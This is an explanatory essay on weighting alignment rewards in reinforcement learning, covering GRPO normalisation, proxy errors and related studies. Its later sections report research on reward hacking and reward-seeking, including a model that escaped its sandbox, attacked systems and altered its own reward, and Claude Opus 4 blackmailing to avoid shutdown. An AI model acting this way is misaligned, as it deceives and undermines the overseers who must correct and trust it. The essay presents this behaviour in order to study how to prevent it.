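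### The calculation for a language model

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad R_i = r_{T,i} + w\,r_{A,i}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers with task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If all four have the same alignment reward, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 at every weight. Now suppose the first answer is correct but breaks a safety rule, so the alignment rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0. At a weight of 100, the total scores are −99, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of −24.5 and a standard deviation of 43. These are the advantages at several weights:

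| Alignment weight | Correct but unsafe | Correct and safe | Each wrong but safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 10 | −1.72 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −1.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

At a weight of 100, the algorithm reinforces the wrong answers almost as strongly as the correct, safe one. The gap between them is 0.02, compared with 2 when the weight is zero. Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 also does almost nothing more to discourage the unsafe answer, because dividing by the spread limits its advantage to $-\sqrt3$, or about −1.73. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which makes all the advantages here about 13 per cent smaller.)

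The task signal disappears only in groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers. When all the answers to a prompt are safe, the model still learns the task at full strength. It therefore loses the most task signal while violations are common, and little when it rarely breaks the rule.

### Rare violations

If a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its answers, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one violation, which is plenty to learn from. A violation that occurs once in a million answers may hardly ever appear in training. A run of 500 updates, each with 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, produces about 4 million answers, of which about four would break the rule.

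If violations become ten times rarer and the weight ten times larger, the average push against them stays the same. But in a training run, the agent gets no penalty for a long time, and then an enormous one. The robot at the driveway, with its one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child, needed a weight of 100,000. In 1,000 training trips across the driveway, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of hitting nobody. It would then learn that crossing saves time and brings no penalty, whatever the weight. With GRPO, a larger weight doesn't make up for rarity even on average, because the advantage of a single violation in a group of 16 can't be lower than −3.87.

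A reward can also give nearly every answer the same score because it measures the wrong thing. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from a safety dataset, using a toxicity classifier to reward harmless answers. The classifier detects toxic language, which the model almost never used, so the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training. An automatic weighting method raised the weight on harmlessness almost sevenfold, and the score stayed at 0.999.

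### Large penalties early in training

An untrained agent breaks rules by accident, and a large penalty can teach it to stop trying before it has found a good way to do the job. Suppose the untrained robot has two habits. On some trips it waits at the gate, which scores −20. On others it wanders about for all 20 steps, crushes two squares of flowers on average, and reaches the door on one trip in ten, just as time runs out. Wandering has an average score of

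$$-20 + \tfrac{1}{10}\times 20 - 2w = -18 - 2w.$$

Wandering is better than waiting only if $w$ is below 1. The threshold weight for this robot is 1.5, so any weight large enough to make going round the bed optimal also teaches the untrained robot to wait. Once it waits on every trip, it has no other behaviour to compare with waiting, so it stops learning and never finds out that going round would score 8. This happens much sooner with a weight of 100 than with a weight of 1.6, because wandering scores 198 points less than waiting at 100 and only 1.2 points less at 1.6.

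The designers could start with a low weight, let the robot learn to deliver parcels by driving straight across, and then raise the weight. Suppose the robot changes its route only slightly at a time after that, so that it must try the corner route before it can discover the way round. At a weight of 1.6, going straight across scores 7.6, the corner route 6.8 and going round 8. The robot keeps driving straight across because it would have to accept a worse score before reaching a better one. At a weight of 3, the scores are 2, 4 and 8, so every small change towards going round improves the score. A larger weight helps training here, but it has to be above 2, which is higher than the threshold in the theorem.

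Large penalties also make it harder to estimate how good an action is. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Suppose a route has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision and the weight is 1,000, so that the average penalty is 1 point per trip. After 100 trips, there is a 90 per cent chance that no collision has occurred, and the penalty estimated from those trips is then 0. If one collision has occurred, the estimate is 10. Going straight across earns only 6 more task points than going round, so overestimating the penalty by 9 points can reverse the ranking. Critics usually learn by reducing their squared error, in which an error of 1,000 counts as much as a million errors of 1, so a single collision can dominate what the critic learns.

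The shape of a penalty can matter more than its weight. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied agents with a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Several unsafe actions can have the same replacement and therefore earn the same reward, so an accurate critic assigns them the same value even if some are closer to being safe. In a navigation example, the agent's chosen action had still not reached the safe region after 50 updates. When the researchers added a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the chosen action and its replacement, the agent converged towards the best safe action. A fixed penalty for every unsafe action would not have guided the agent towards the safe region at any weight, because it would have lowered the value of all unsafe actions by the same amount.

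Markgraf and colleagues tested weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for this penalty on four control problems. The larger weights could make performance much worse on the simplest problem, balancing a pendulum. With one of their two algorithms, the best penalty clearly helped the agent balance the pendulum and a quadrotor, but it slightly harmed performance on a navigation task where the shortest safe route passes close to obstacles.

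### When one reward rises and another falls

Even when the samples contain enough contrast, an update that raises the weighted sum can lower one of its parts. Lu and Jiang derive a simple rule for this. Suppose each update maximises the weighted score $s$ minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. A small update of size $\eta$ then multiplies the probability of each answer by about $1+\eta(s-\bar s)$, so the average of any reward $r$ changes by approximately

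$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with high scores also tend to have a high $r$. For the alignment reward and a weighted sum, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_A,\; r_T + w\,r_A) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_T) + w\,\mathrm{Var}(r_A).$$

If the answers differ at all in alignment reward, the variance is positive, so a large enough weight makes the next small update improve alignment. This is a step-by-step counterpart of the 2021 theorem. If they do not differ, the variance and the covariance are both zero, which is the case of missing contrast again.

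In the group with one correct but unsafe answer, the covariance between the two rewards is −0.125. The variance is 0.1875 for the alignment reward and 0.25 for the task reward. The update therefore improves the alignment reward if $w$ is above 0.67 and the task reward if $w$ is below 2, so both improve between these weights. At a weight of 100, the update makes the model safer but less accurate.

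The rule covers only one small update, and the covariances change as the model does. Lu and Jiang found that it explained some declines but not others. They trained models on mathematics problems, giving equal weight to correct answers, short answers and clearly laid-out steps. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, accuracy reached about 50 per cent and then fell to 36 per cent, although its covariance with the weighted score was almost never negative on any prompt. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the same model ended at 54 per cent. Training on all three rewards shortened its answers from about 1,000 words or word fragments to 113, compared with 505 after training on accuracy alone.

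They call it cross-objective interference when one reward falls well below its peak while another keeps improving. They tested ten ways of combining the rewards, including their own, on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the reward that fell every time. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, it occurred in 21 of 30.

The model mattered more than the method. All but one of the 19 cases involved the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three rewards, and only equal weighting caused interference. Larger models showed the same split, with accuracy falling from 67 to 51 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rising from 31 to 80 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Weights that work for one model may therefore fail for its successor.

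Lu and Jiang found little conflict between the gradients of different rewards in three models, even where accuracy fell. Gradients conflict when the small change that most improves one reward lowers another, which is a common explanation for such a fall. A correction like the one in SAVeR2, which removes the part of a safety update that works against reasoning, would therefore have had little to remove. Lu and Jiang suspect instead that the easiest rewards dominate, since almost any model can write a shorter answer but solving a harder problem takes skill. If they are right, safety rewards carry a similar risk whenever refusing is the easiest way to earn them.

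### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards before dividing by their spread, which discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers that can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. Answers that earn 0 and 2 points get the same advantages as answers that earn 0 and 1, because dividing by the spread cancels the difference. Satisfying both requirements therefore earns an answer no more credit than satisfying one.

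Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within its group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights, adds them up and rescales the totals across the batch of prompts. With a weight of 1, the totals in the earlier example before this rescaling are −0.73 for the correct but unsafe answer, 1.58 for the correct and safe answer, and −0.42 for each wrong but safe answer. GRPO at the same weight gives the unsafe answer and the wrong ones the same score.

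The units of the rewards also stop mattering. The normalised alignment reward is the same whether the penalty for a violation is 1 or 100, so the weight directly sets how much alignment counts in training. But normalising discards some information about severity. A group whose only violation has a penalty of 1 produces the same alignment signal as one whose only violation has a penalty of 1,000.

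GDPO does not make very large weights safe to use. If 15 per cent of groups contain a violation and the weight is 100, the rescaling across the batch shrinks a typical task advantage from 1 to about 0.03, even in groups without a violation. GRPO would leave the task signal in those groups at full strength.

In experiments with more moderate weights, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. With GRPO, 76 per cent of its outputs had the correct format and its average accuracy was 30.2 per cent. With GDPO, the figures were 81 and 32.8 per cent. When they used GRPO without dividing by the spread, as some developers do, the model never learned the format.

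Their most relevant experiment changed the weights when one objective was much easier than the other. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters earned a reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Keeping an answer short is far easier than getting it right. Liu and colleagues held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, which should have produced more long answers. They also tried a version that paid the length reward only for correct answers. These are the shares of answers over the limit on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

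| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length reward only if correct | GDPO, length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Before training, 86 per cent of the model's answers were over the limit. Halving the weight of the ordinary length reward made almost no difference, and cutting it to a quarter made only a small one. Accuracy stayed below its original 55.4 per cent. With GDPO, it was 53.1 per cent at equal weights and 54.7 per cent when correctness had four times the weight of length.

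Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct had a larger effect. At equal weights, accuracy with GDPO rose to 57.7 per cent, and lowering the length weight now increased the number of long answers at every step. Designers who want to put safety first could similarly give the task reward only for safe answers. However, Liu and colleagues did not test a safety reward, and the model could still learn from an unsafe answer only if one appeared among the samples.

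### Changing the weights during training

If one reward is easier than another, the best weights may change during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to adjust the training signal (*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, 2025). They first compared fixed weights on Qwen3-8B, again rewarding accuracy, brevity and clarity. Raising accuracy's share of the total weight from 25 to 50 per cent changed average accuracy by at most about one percentage point under each of three training algorithms, and lowered it under two of them.

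Their first method multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on how far the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. The ratios between the weights stay the same. Compared with fixed weights, the method improved all three objectives in four of nine settings and gave mixed results in the others. One of the four used GRPO, which divides the scores by their spread. The factor multiplies both equally, so it should cancel, and the improvement in that setting probably has another cause, such as chance.

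The second method moves weight towards the objectives the model can currently learn most from. Lu and colleagues report that it produced better combinations of the three objectives than fixed weights on Qwen3-8B. In the later interference experiments, which had two of the same authors, it did no better than equal weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both reached a final accuracy of 36 per cent. The method is a doubtful choice for a reward that must come first. When a safety score stops improving, the method would reduce its weight because the model has little more to learn from it, but the full weight may still be needed to keep the model from becoming less safe.

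Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises the weight of any reward whose covariance with the training signal falls below a target, and it never lowers a weight. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest target they tried increased accuracy's share of the total weight from 33 to 74 per cent. Final accuracy rose from 36 to 44 per cent, and answers became somewhat longer. Peak accuracy barely changed, so most of the gain came from a slower decline afterwards.

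The increase in weight can also come too late. In a test on summarising news articles, Lu and Jiang rewarded coverage of important content, faithfulness and brevity. The summaries shrank to about four tokens, and the coverage score fell from 0.24 to 0.05. COVER raised the weight on coverage at every step, eventually to 68 per cent of the total, but coverage still ended at 0.05. After ten steps the weight was only 35 per cent of the total, and the score had already fallen by nearly half. The later increases may have had little effect because a model that writes only tiny summaries rarely produces a longer one for comparison.

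### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Another approach is to train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, do this with a method called PRISM. They train one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that represents failure on any of them. All the policies share one network and differ mainly in a short learned prefix that the network reads with the question. To choose each token, the system takes the scores that the policies give to every possible token and combines them:

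$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1.$$

Here $z_k^+$ are the scores from the positive policy for reward $k$, $z^-$ are those from the negative policy, and the $\alpha_k$ are weights. Developers can change the $\alpha_k$ after training, so they can try a larger safety weight without retraining. The method needs more computation and memory, because the network must run once for each policy at every token.

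Liang and colleagues tested this on science questions, with one reward for correct answers and another for the required format. On a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, PRISM had an overall score of 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO and 41.4 for GRPO. Most of this difference came from format. On the harder of the two question sets, 81 per cent of PRISM's answers had the right format and 33 per cent were correct, compared with 26 and 28 per cent for GDPO. On a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, which already did better on format, PRISM led GRPO by only 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues also report that PRISM had the best results on tests of helpfulness and safety among the reinforcement-learning methods they compared.

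Even when policies are mixed, the safety policy needs training samples both with and without violations. If no samples contain violations, it has nothing to learn from, and giving it a larger weight afterwards would not make the system safer. The ideal mixture also maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus penalties for failures and for drift, so a violation can remain possible at every finite weight, as it did for the fine-tuned models with a divergence penalty.

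### Where a larger weight worked as intended

Raising a weight works best when ordinary samples differ clearly on the reward in question. Lu and Jiang show this in a test of instruction following with a Qwen2.5 model. Their helpfulness reward simply counts words, up to a limit of 150, so nearly every group of answers contains some that score higher than others. They compared four sets of fixed weights:

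| Weights for helpfulness, instructions and brevity | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

A larger weight brought the helpfulness score almost to its maximum, but the model followed fewer instructions. The brevity score was higher in the last two rows than in the first, although brevity had a lower weight in those rows. The brevity score measures whether an answer is shorter than the average so far in training, so it can improve even when answers get longer.

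A combined reward can also work for safety itself. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for refusing harmful requests and penalised them for refusing harmless ones. For harmless requests, they added a bonus for answers that were more helpful than the group average. The bonus was never negative, so it did not disturb the safety signal by penalising safe but mediocre answers. They also instructed the model to consider whether each request was safe and gave it a sentence to use for refusals. This made correct responses more likely at the start of training, so the algorithm had good behaviour to reinforce.

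Fewer than 200 updates produced large improvements. On a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the success rate of an automated attack that rewrites harmful requests fell from 68 to 5 per cent. The model also accepted slightly more harmless requests, 91 per cent instead of 89, and its score on school mathematics rose by 4.4 points. But a Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics, and a larger Qwen2.5 model accepted 93 per cent of harmless requests instead of 96. Zhang and colleagues do not report varying the balance between the two rewards, so their success is stronger evidence that well-chosen prompts and rewards help than that a large weight does.

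## When a high alignment reward does not mean an aligned policy

Suppose the designers have found a sufficient weight and trained an agent that earns the highest possible alignment reward. The agent can still do harm if the reward measures the wrong thing. It can also do harm in situations that never came up in training, even if the reward is perfect.

### The weight multiplies the errors too

An alignment reward is a proxy for what the designers want, so a policy's measured alignment value differs from its true one. Let $V_A$ now stand for the true value and $E$ for the error, so that the measured value is $V_A + E$. The agent maximises

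$$V_T + w(V_A + E) = V_T + wV_A + wE.$$

Dividing by $w$ gives the equivalent objective $V_T/w + V_A + E$. Raising $w$ therefore makes the task count for less, but it doesn't change how much the error $E$ counts relative to true alignment $V_A$.

Suppose a camera above the flower bed counts damaged squares. It is accurate when the robot drives across the bed. When the robot goes round, the camera sometimes counts the robot's shadow as damage, which leads to an average deduction of 0.5. The robot can also drag a plastic sheet over the bed before going round. This takes three extra steps and flattens nine squares of flowers, but the camera detects only plastic, so there is no deduction for damage.

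| Policy | $V_T$ | True $V_A$ | Measured | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=3$ | Sum, $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the bed | 14 | −4 | −4 | 10 | 2 | −26 |
| Round the bed | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Cover the bed, then go round | 5 | −9 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At an alignment weight of 1, the robot crushes four squares to save time. At 3, it behaves as the designers want. At any weight above 6, it covers the bed, which does more than twice as much damage as the robot does with no alignment reward. Designers who raised the weight from 1 to 10 to be safe would see the measured alignment value improve from −4 to 0. The 2021 theorem still holds, because covering the bed is the best policy for the reward that the camera gives.

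A short calculation separates the two sources of harm. Let $\pi$ be the policy that maximises the measured sum, and let a star mark the policy that is truly aligned-optimal. Since $\pi$ has at least as high a sum,

$$V_A^* - V_A^\pi \;\le\; \frac{V_T^\pi - V_T^*}{w} + (E^\pi - E^*).$$

The left-hand side is the alignment the agent loses. The first term on the right is the most it can lose because of the task reward, and this shrinks as $w$ grows. The second term is the most it can lose because of the error, and this is not divided by $w$. If no policy's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the second term is at most $2\varepsilon$. Nayebi's bound on failures levels off at large safety weights for the same reason.

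Designers can usually check the error in the alignment reward only on ordinary behaviour, while training searches for policies with unusually high scores. A policy can score that high because it is very safe or because the error favours it. If true alignment and error are independent and have the same normal distribution, then on average half of a top policy's lead over the average policy is error. If the error takes more extreme values than true alignment does, nearly all of the lead may be error. Over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the measured reward while the true reward falls. Penalties can also train an agent to hide its violations, because they apply only to violations the grader detects.

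### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Developers often learn a reward by showing people pairs of short stretches of behaviour, asking which is better, and fitting a reward that explains the answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error this method tends to produce. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that concludes she likes them will serve her more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

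They show how much damage this can do with a three-state environment. Suppose an agent waits for a machine that has a 1 in 15 chance of becoming free at each step. Waiting gives no reward. The agent then inspects the machine, for a reward of -1, and completes a job, for a reward of 20, before waiting again. One cycle takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. The agent can also stay where it is and repeat the inspection.

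People approve of inspections because they lead to finished jobs, so suppose the learned reward for an inspection is 2 instead of −1. A full cycle then earns a learned reward of 22 in 17 steps, or 1.29 per step, while inspecting the same machine forever earns 2 per step. The best policy for the learned reward therefore never finishes a job, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment.

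Marklund and colleagues measure how far a learned reward $\hat r$ confuses means and ends by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Leaving aside changes of scale and constants,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of a state, which includes the reward an optimal agent can expect later. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of 0.13 is enough to trap the agent in inspections. Their first theorem is that no positive level of confusion is safe in general. However small $\beta$ is, the best policy for the learned reward is the worst possible by the true one if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

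The second theorem explains how the confusion arises. Suppose people compare single steps and take into account what they expect to happen afterwards, while the learning method assumes that they judge only the reward so far. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals $V_*$ plus a constant, so $\beta$ is 1. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

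The first theorem covers only the three-state environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states but can easily repeat a less rewarding step towards them. They cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents played Atari games with learned rewards. These rewards tended to be highly shaped, meaning that agents were also rewarded for progress towards a goal. If a reward like this serves as the alignment reward, a separate task reward for finished jobs might still get the agent to stop inspecting and move on, but a large alignment weight removes that safeguard.

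### Tastes that come along with safety

People who compare an agent's behaviour also have tastes unrelated to safety. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) analyse a crowd whose members want different things but all object to unsafe behaviour. Each person's reward has a personal part and a shared penalty of $K$ for every unsafe step.

If a trip has $L$ steps and nobody's personal reward for a step exceeds $m$ in size, the personal rewards for two trips differ by at most $2Lm$. If $K$ is larger than $2Lm$, everyone prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons then ranks safe trips above unsafe ones too. They also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all trips exactly as that group does. That share depends on people's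 tastes but is always more than half.

They tested this in six simulated environments by adding a learned reward to the reward for a new task. In the table, an agent trained with the true safety rule has a task score of 1, and an agent trained on the task alone has a violation score of 1. Every group supplied the same amount of data, and both learned rewards had the same weight as the task reward.

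| Reward added to the task reward | Task score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Learned from ordinary preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Learned from preferences about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The last two rows use the same kind of weighted sum, so most of the lost performance probably comes from the tastes reflected in the learned reward. The problem was worse when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. With nine times as much weight on the learned reward as on the task, the agent was safe on every task but did well only on tasks that suited the majority. With the weights reversed, it scored well but was often unsafe.

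Lin and Brown get better results by learning a set of safe skills from the crowd and using the task reward to choose among them. This gave an average task score of about 0.92, with few violations. They generated the preferences from known rewards. Real people are less consistent about safety, so their preferences could give different results. Lin and Brown kept $K$ at 10 because a larger penalty made the agents explore much less.

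### Different habits with the same reward

Now suppose the alignment reward is perfect, but every flower in the training garden is red. One robot has learned to avoid flowers and another has learned to avoid anything red. They take the same routes in training, so they have the same task and alignment values, and their weighted sums are equal at every $w$. In a garden with yellow flowers, the second robot will drive across the flower bed.

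*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known real case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Multiplying the coin reward by a thousand would not have changed this, because running to the right earned the same reward in training.

The same is true of a language model fine-tuned with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, because the optimal model changes the odds between two answers only if their total rewards differ. If two ways of answering earn the same reward, a model that starts out nine times as likely to use one as the other will still be nine times as likely to use it after training, whatever the alignment weight. Without such a penalty, the imbalance can grow, because the model produces the more common kind of answer more often, so training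 reinforces it more often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

An unintended habit can also spread because it tends to occur in the same answers as the intended one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. It has the same form as the covariance rule that Lu and Jiang apply to rewards, but it also holds for traits that no reward measures. If $s$ is a score for some trait of an answer, a small update on a weighted sum changes the average of $s$ roughly in proportion to

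$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, r_T) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, r_A).$$

A large alignment weight $w$ strengthens any behavior that correlates with a high alignment reward in training. If the safest answers in training are also the most apologetic, raising $w$ makes the model more apologetic.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the trained model followed almost every hint in a test where all of them were wrong. Following hints had often led to correct answers in training, so the reward strengthened that behavior. The changes the equation predicted closely matched the measured ones.

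### Learning to please the grader

A model can earn high reward in almost any environment by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but differently when the grader makes a mistake or the model believes that nobody is grading it.

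To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an early and a late stage of a training run that had no safety training.

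| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model also matched the grader's style more often, such as in the type of quotation marks it used. In a separate experiment, training an open model from OpenAI to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

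These results need some caution because the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the model had before reading them. The measurements also cover mainly coding tasks. Most importantly, the o3 run included no alignment reward, so it does not show what a large one would have done. A reward-seeking model would probably have behaved well wherever it expected a heavily weighted alignment reward, so high scores on alignment tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

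Training on more varied tasks may encourage reward-seeking, even though it is the usual remedy for other bad habits. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. This may be because reward-seeking works in every environment, so any update can reinforce it. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by 1,000 of them. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 10, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced by all 10,000.

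A real disposition to follow the rules has the same advantage over narrow tricks, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over alignment. A reward-seeking policy and an aligned one earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong, and there the reward-seeking policy earns more. If the mistake is in the alignment reward, a larger alignment weight increases the difference.

### Good behaviour that stops at the edge of a setting

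Developers of language models usually train alignment in some settings and task skills in others. A model can therefore earn a high alignment reward in conversations and still learn quite different behavior when it trains on automatically graded tasks. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed this up with their own training environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

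A later Anthropic experiment shows how far such misbehaviour can go. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a Claude model on tasks that it could solve by cheating. The tasks came from 80 environments, all taken from Anthropic's real training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). In simulations, the trained model tried to escape from its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and altered its own reward function. Before this training, it had never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

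In ordinary conversation, however, the same model was no worse than the regular version. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But it would do such things when the experimenters told it that it would be graded and made the grader obvious. Alignment training had been effective in the settings where it applied, while cheating had been rewarded in the others. A larger alignment weight in conversations would not obviously have changed what the model learned from the graded tasks.

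ITmedia reports that Anthropic reviewed its training environments in 2026 and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that models could earn by cheating.

The same gap appeared in earlier work. Anthropic reported in 2024 that models trained on a series of tasks with faulty rewards sometimes overwrote their own reward, at similar rates with or without harmlessness training. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of the scenarios where it faced being shut down. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic attributes this to its alignment training, most of which at the time used conversations and did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools. Anthropic found that examples of good behaviour were not enough to fix the problem, and that teaching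 the model why the behaviour was wrong worked better. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way.

Alignment training can also fail when later rewards conflict with it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 updates, it gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for a copy never taught the constitution. After 120 updates, the two rates were about the same. For 92 per cent of the harmful answers from the constitution-trained model, its reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply.

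In another version, the model still earned a reward for following the constitution, but only on other prompts. This slowed the change, but 65 per cent of the answers to the rewritten requests were harmful after 120 updates. The alignment weight was in effect zero on the prompts where harm was rewarded, so the model could improve there only by generalising from the rest. A similar mixture did not reduce cheating on coding tasks. This resembles the reversal that Brennan, Lo and Zhao calculated for an idealised agent, in which earlier good experience delays bad behaviour without preventing it.

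Explaining the rules did not help much here. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave reasons for their rules with one that gave none, and the models learned to break the rules about as easily in both cases. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, since good reasons may help a model in unfamiliar situations and still be overridden by a reward that directly contradicts them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another way of limiting the damage, training a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on rewards as compatible with good character, so that learning to cheat would not make the model worse in other ways. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment.

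### Alignment training that carries over

There is also good evidence that models apply what they learn from alignment rewards to new situations. Khursheed and colleagues found that even after learning to cheat on coding tasks, their constitution-trained models cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks. They also cite work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later training on capabilities, and work in which models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than other models did. But they also cite a study in which a small share of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

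*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) is the most direct test of a weighted penalty. Shen built office-like tasks that an agent can complete within the rules, though breaking a rule earns more reward. In one task, the agent has to finish a set of computing jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service, but it can get more work done by exceeding the limit. Shen trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the task reward alone, and another on the task reward minus 1 point whenever it broke any rule during a task.

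Every violation therefore has the same alignment gap, 1, and the threshold weight for a task is simply the reward of the best rule-breaking solution minus that of the best permitted one. These are the results on the computing task, where a work score of 1 means that the agent finished everything:

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule | 27% | 75% | 8% |
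| Jobs completed without a violation | 73% | 25% | 92% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Work done when extra requests were allowed | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When the limit was higher, the agent trained with the penalty used the extra requests and did almost as much work as the copy trained on the task reward alone, so the penalty had not simply made it more cautious. The penalty worked less well when Shen added it after a model had already learned to break the rules, and violations fell only partly.

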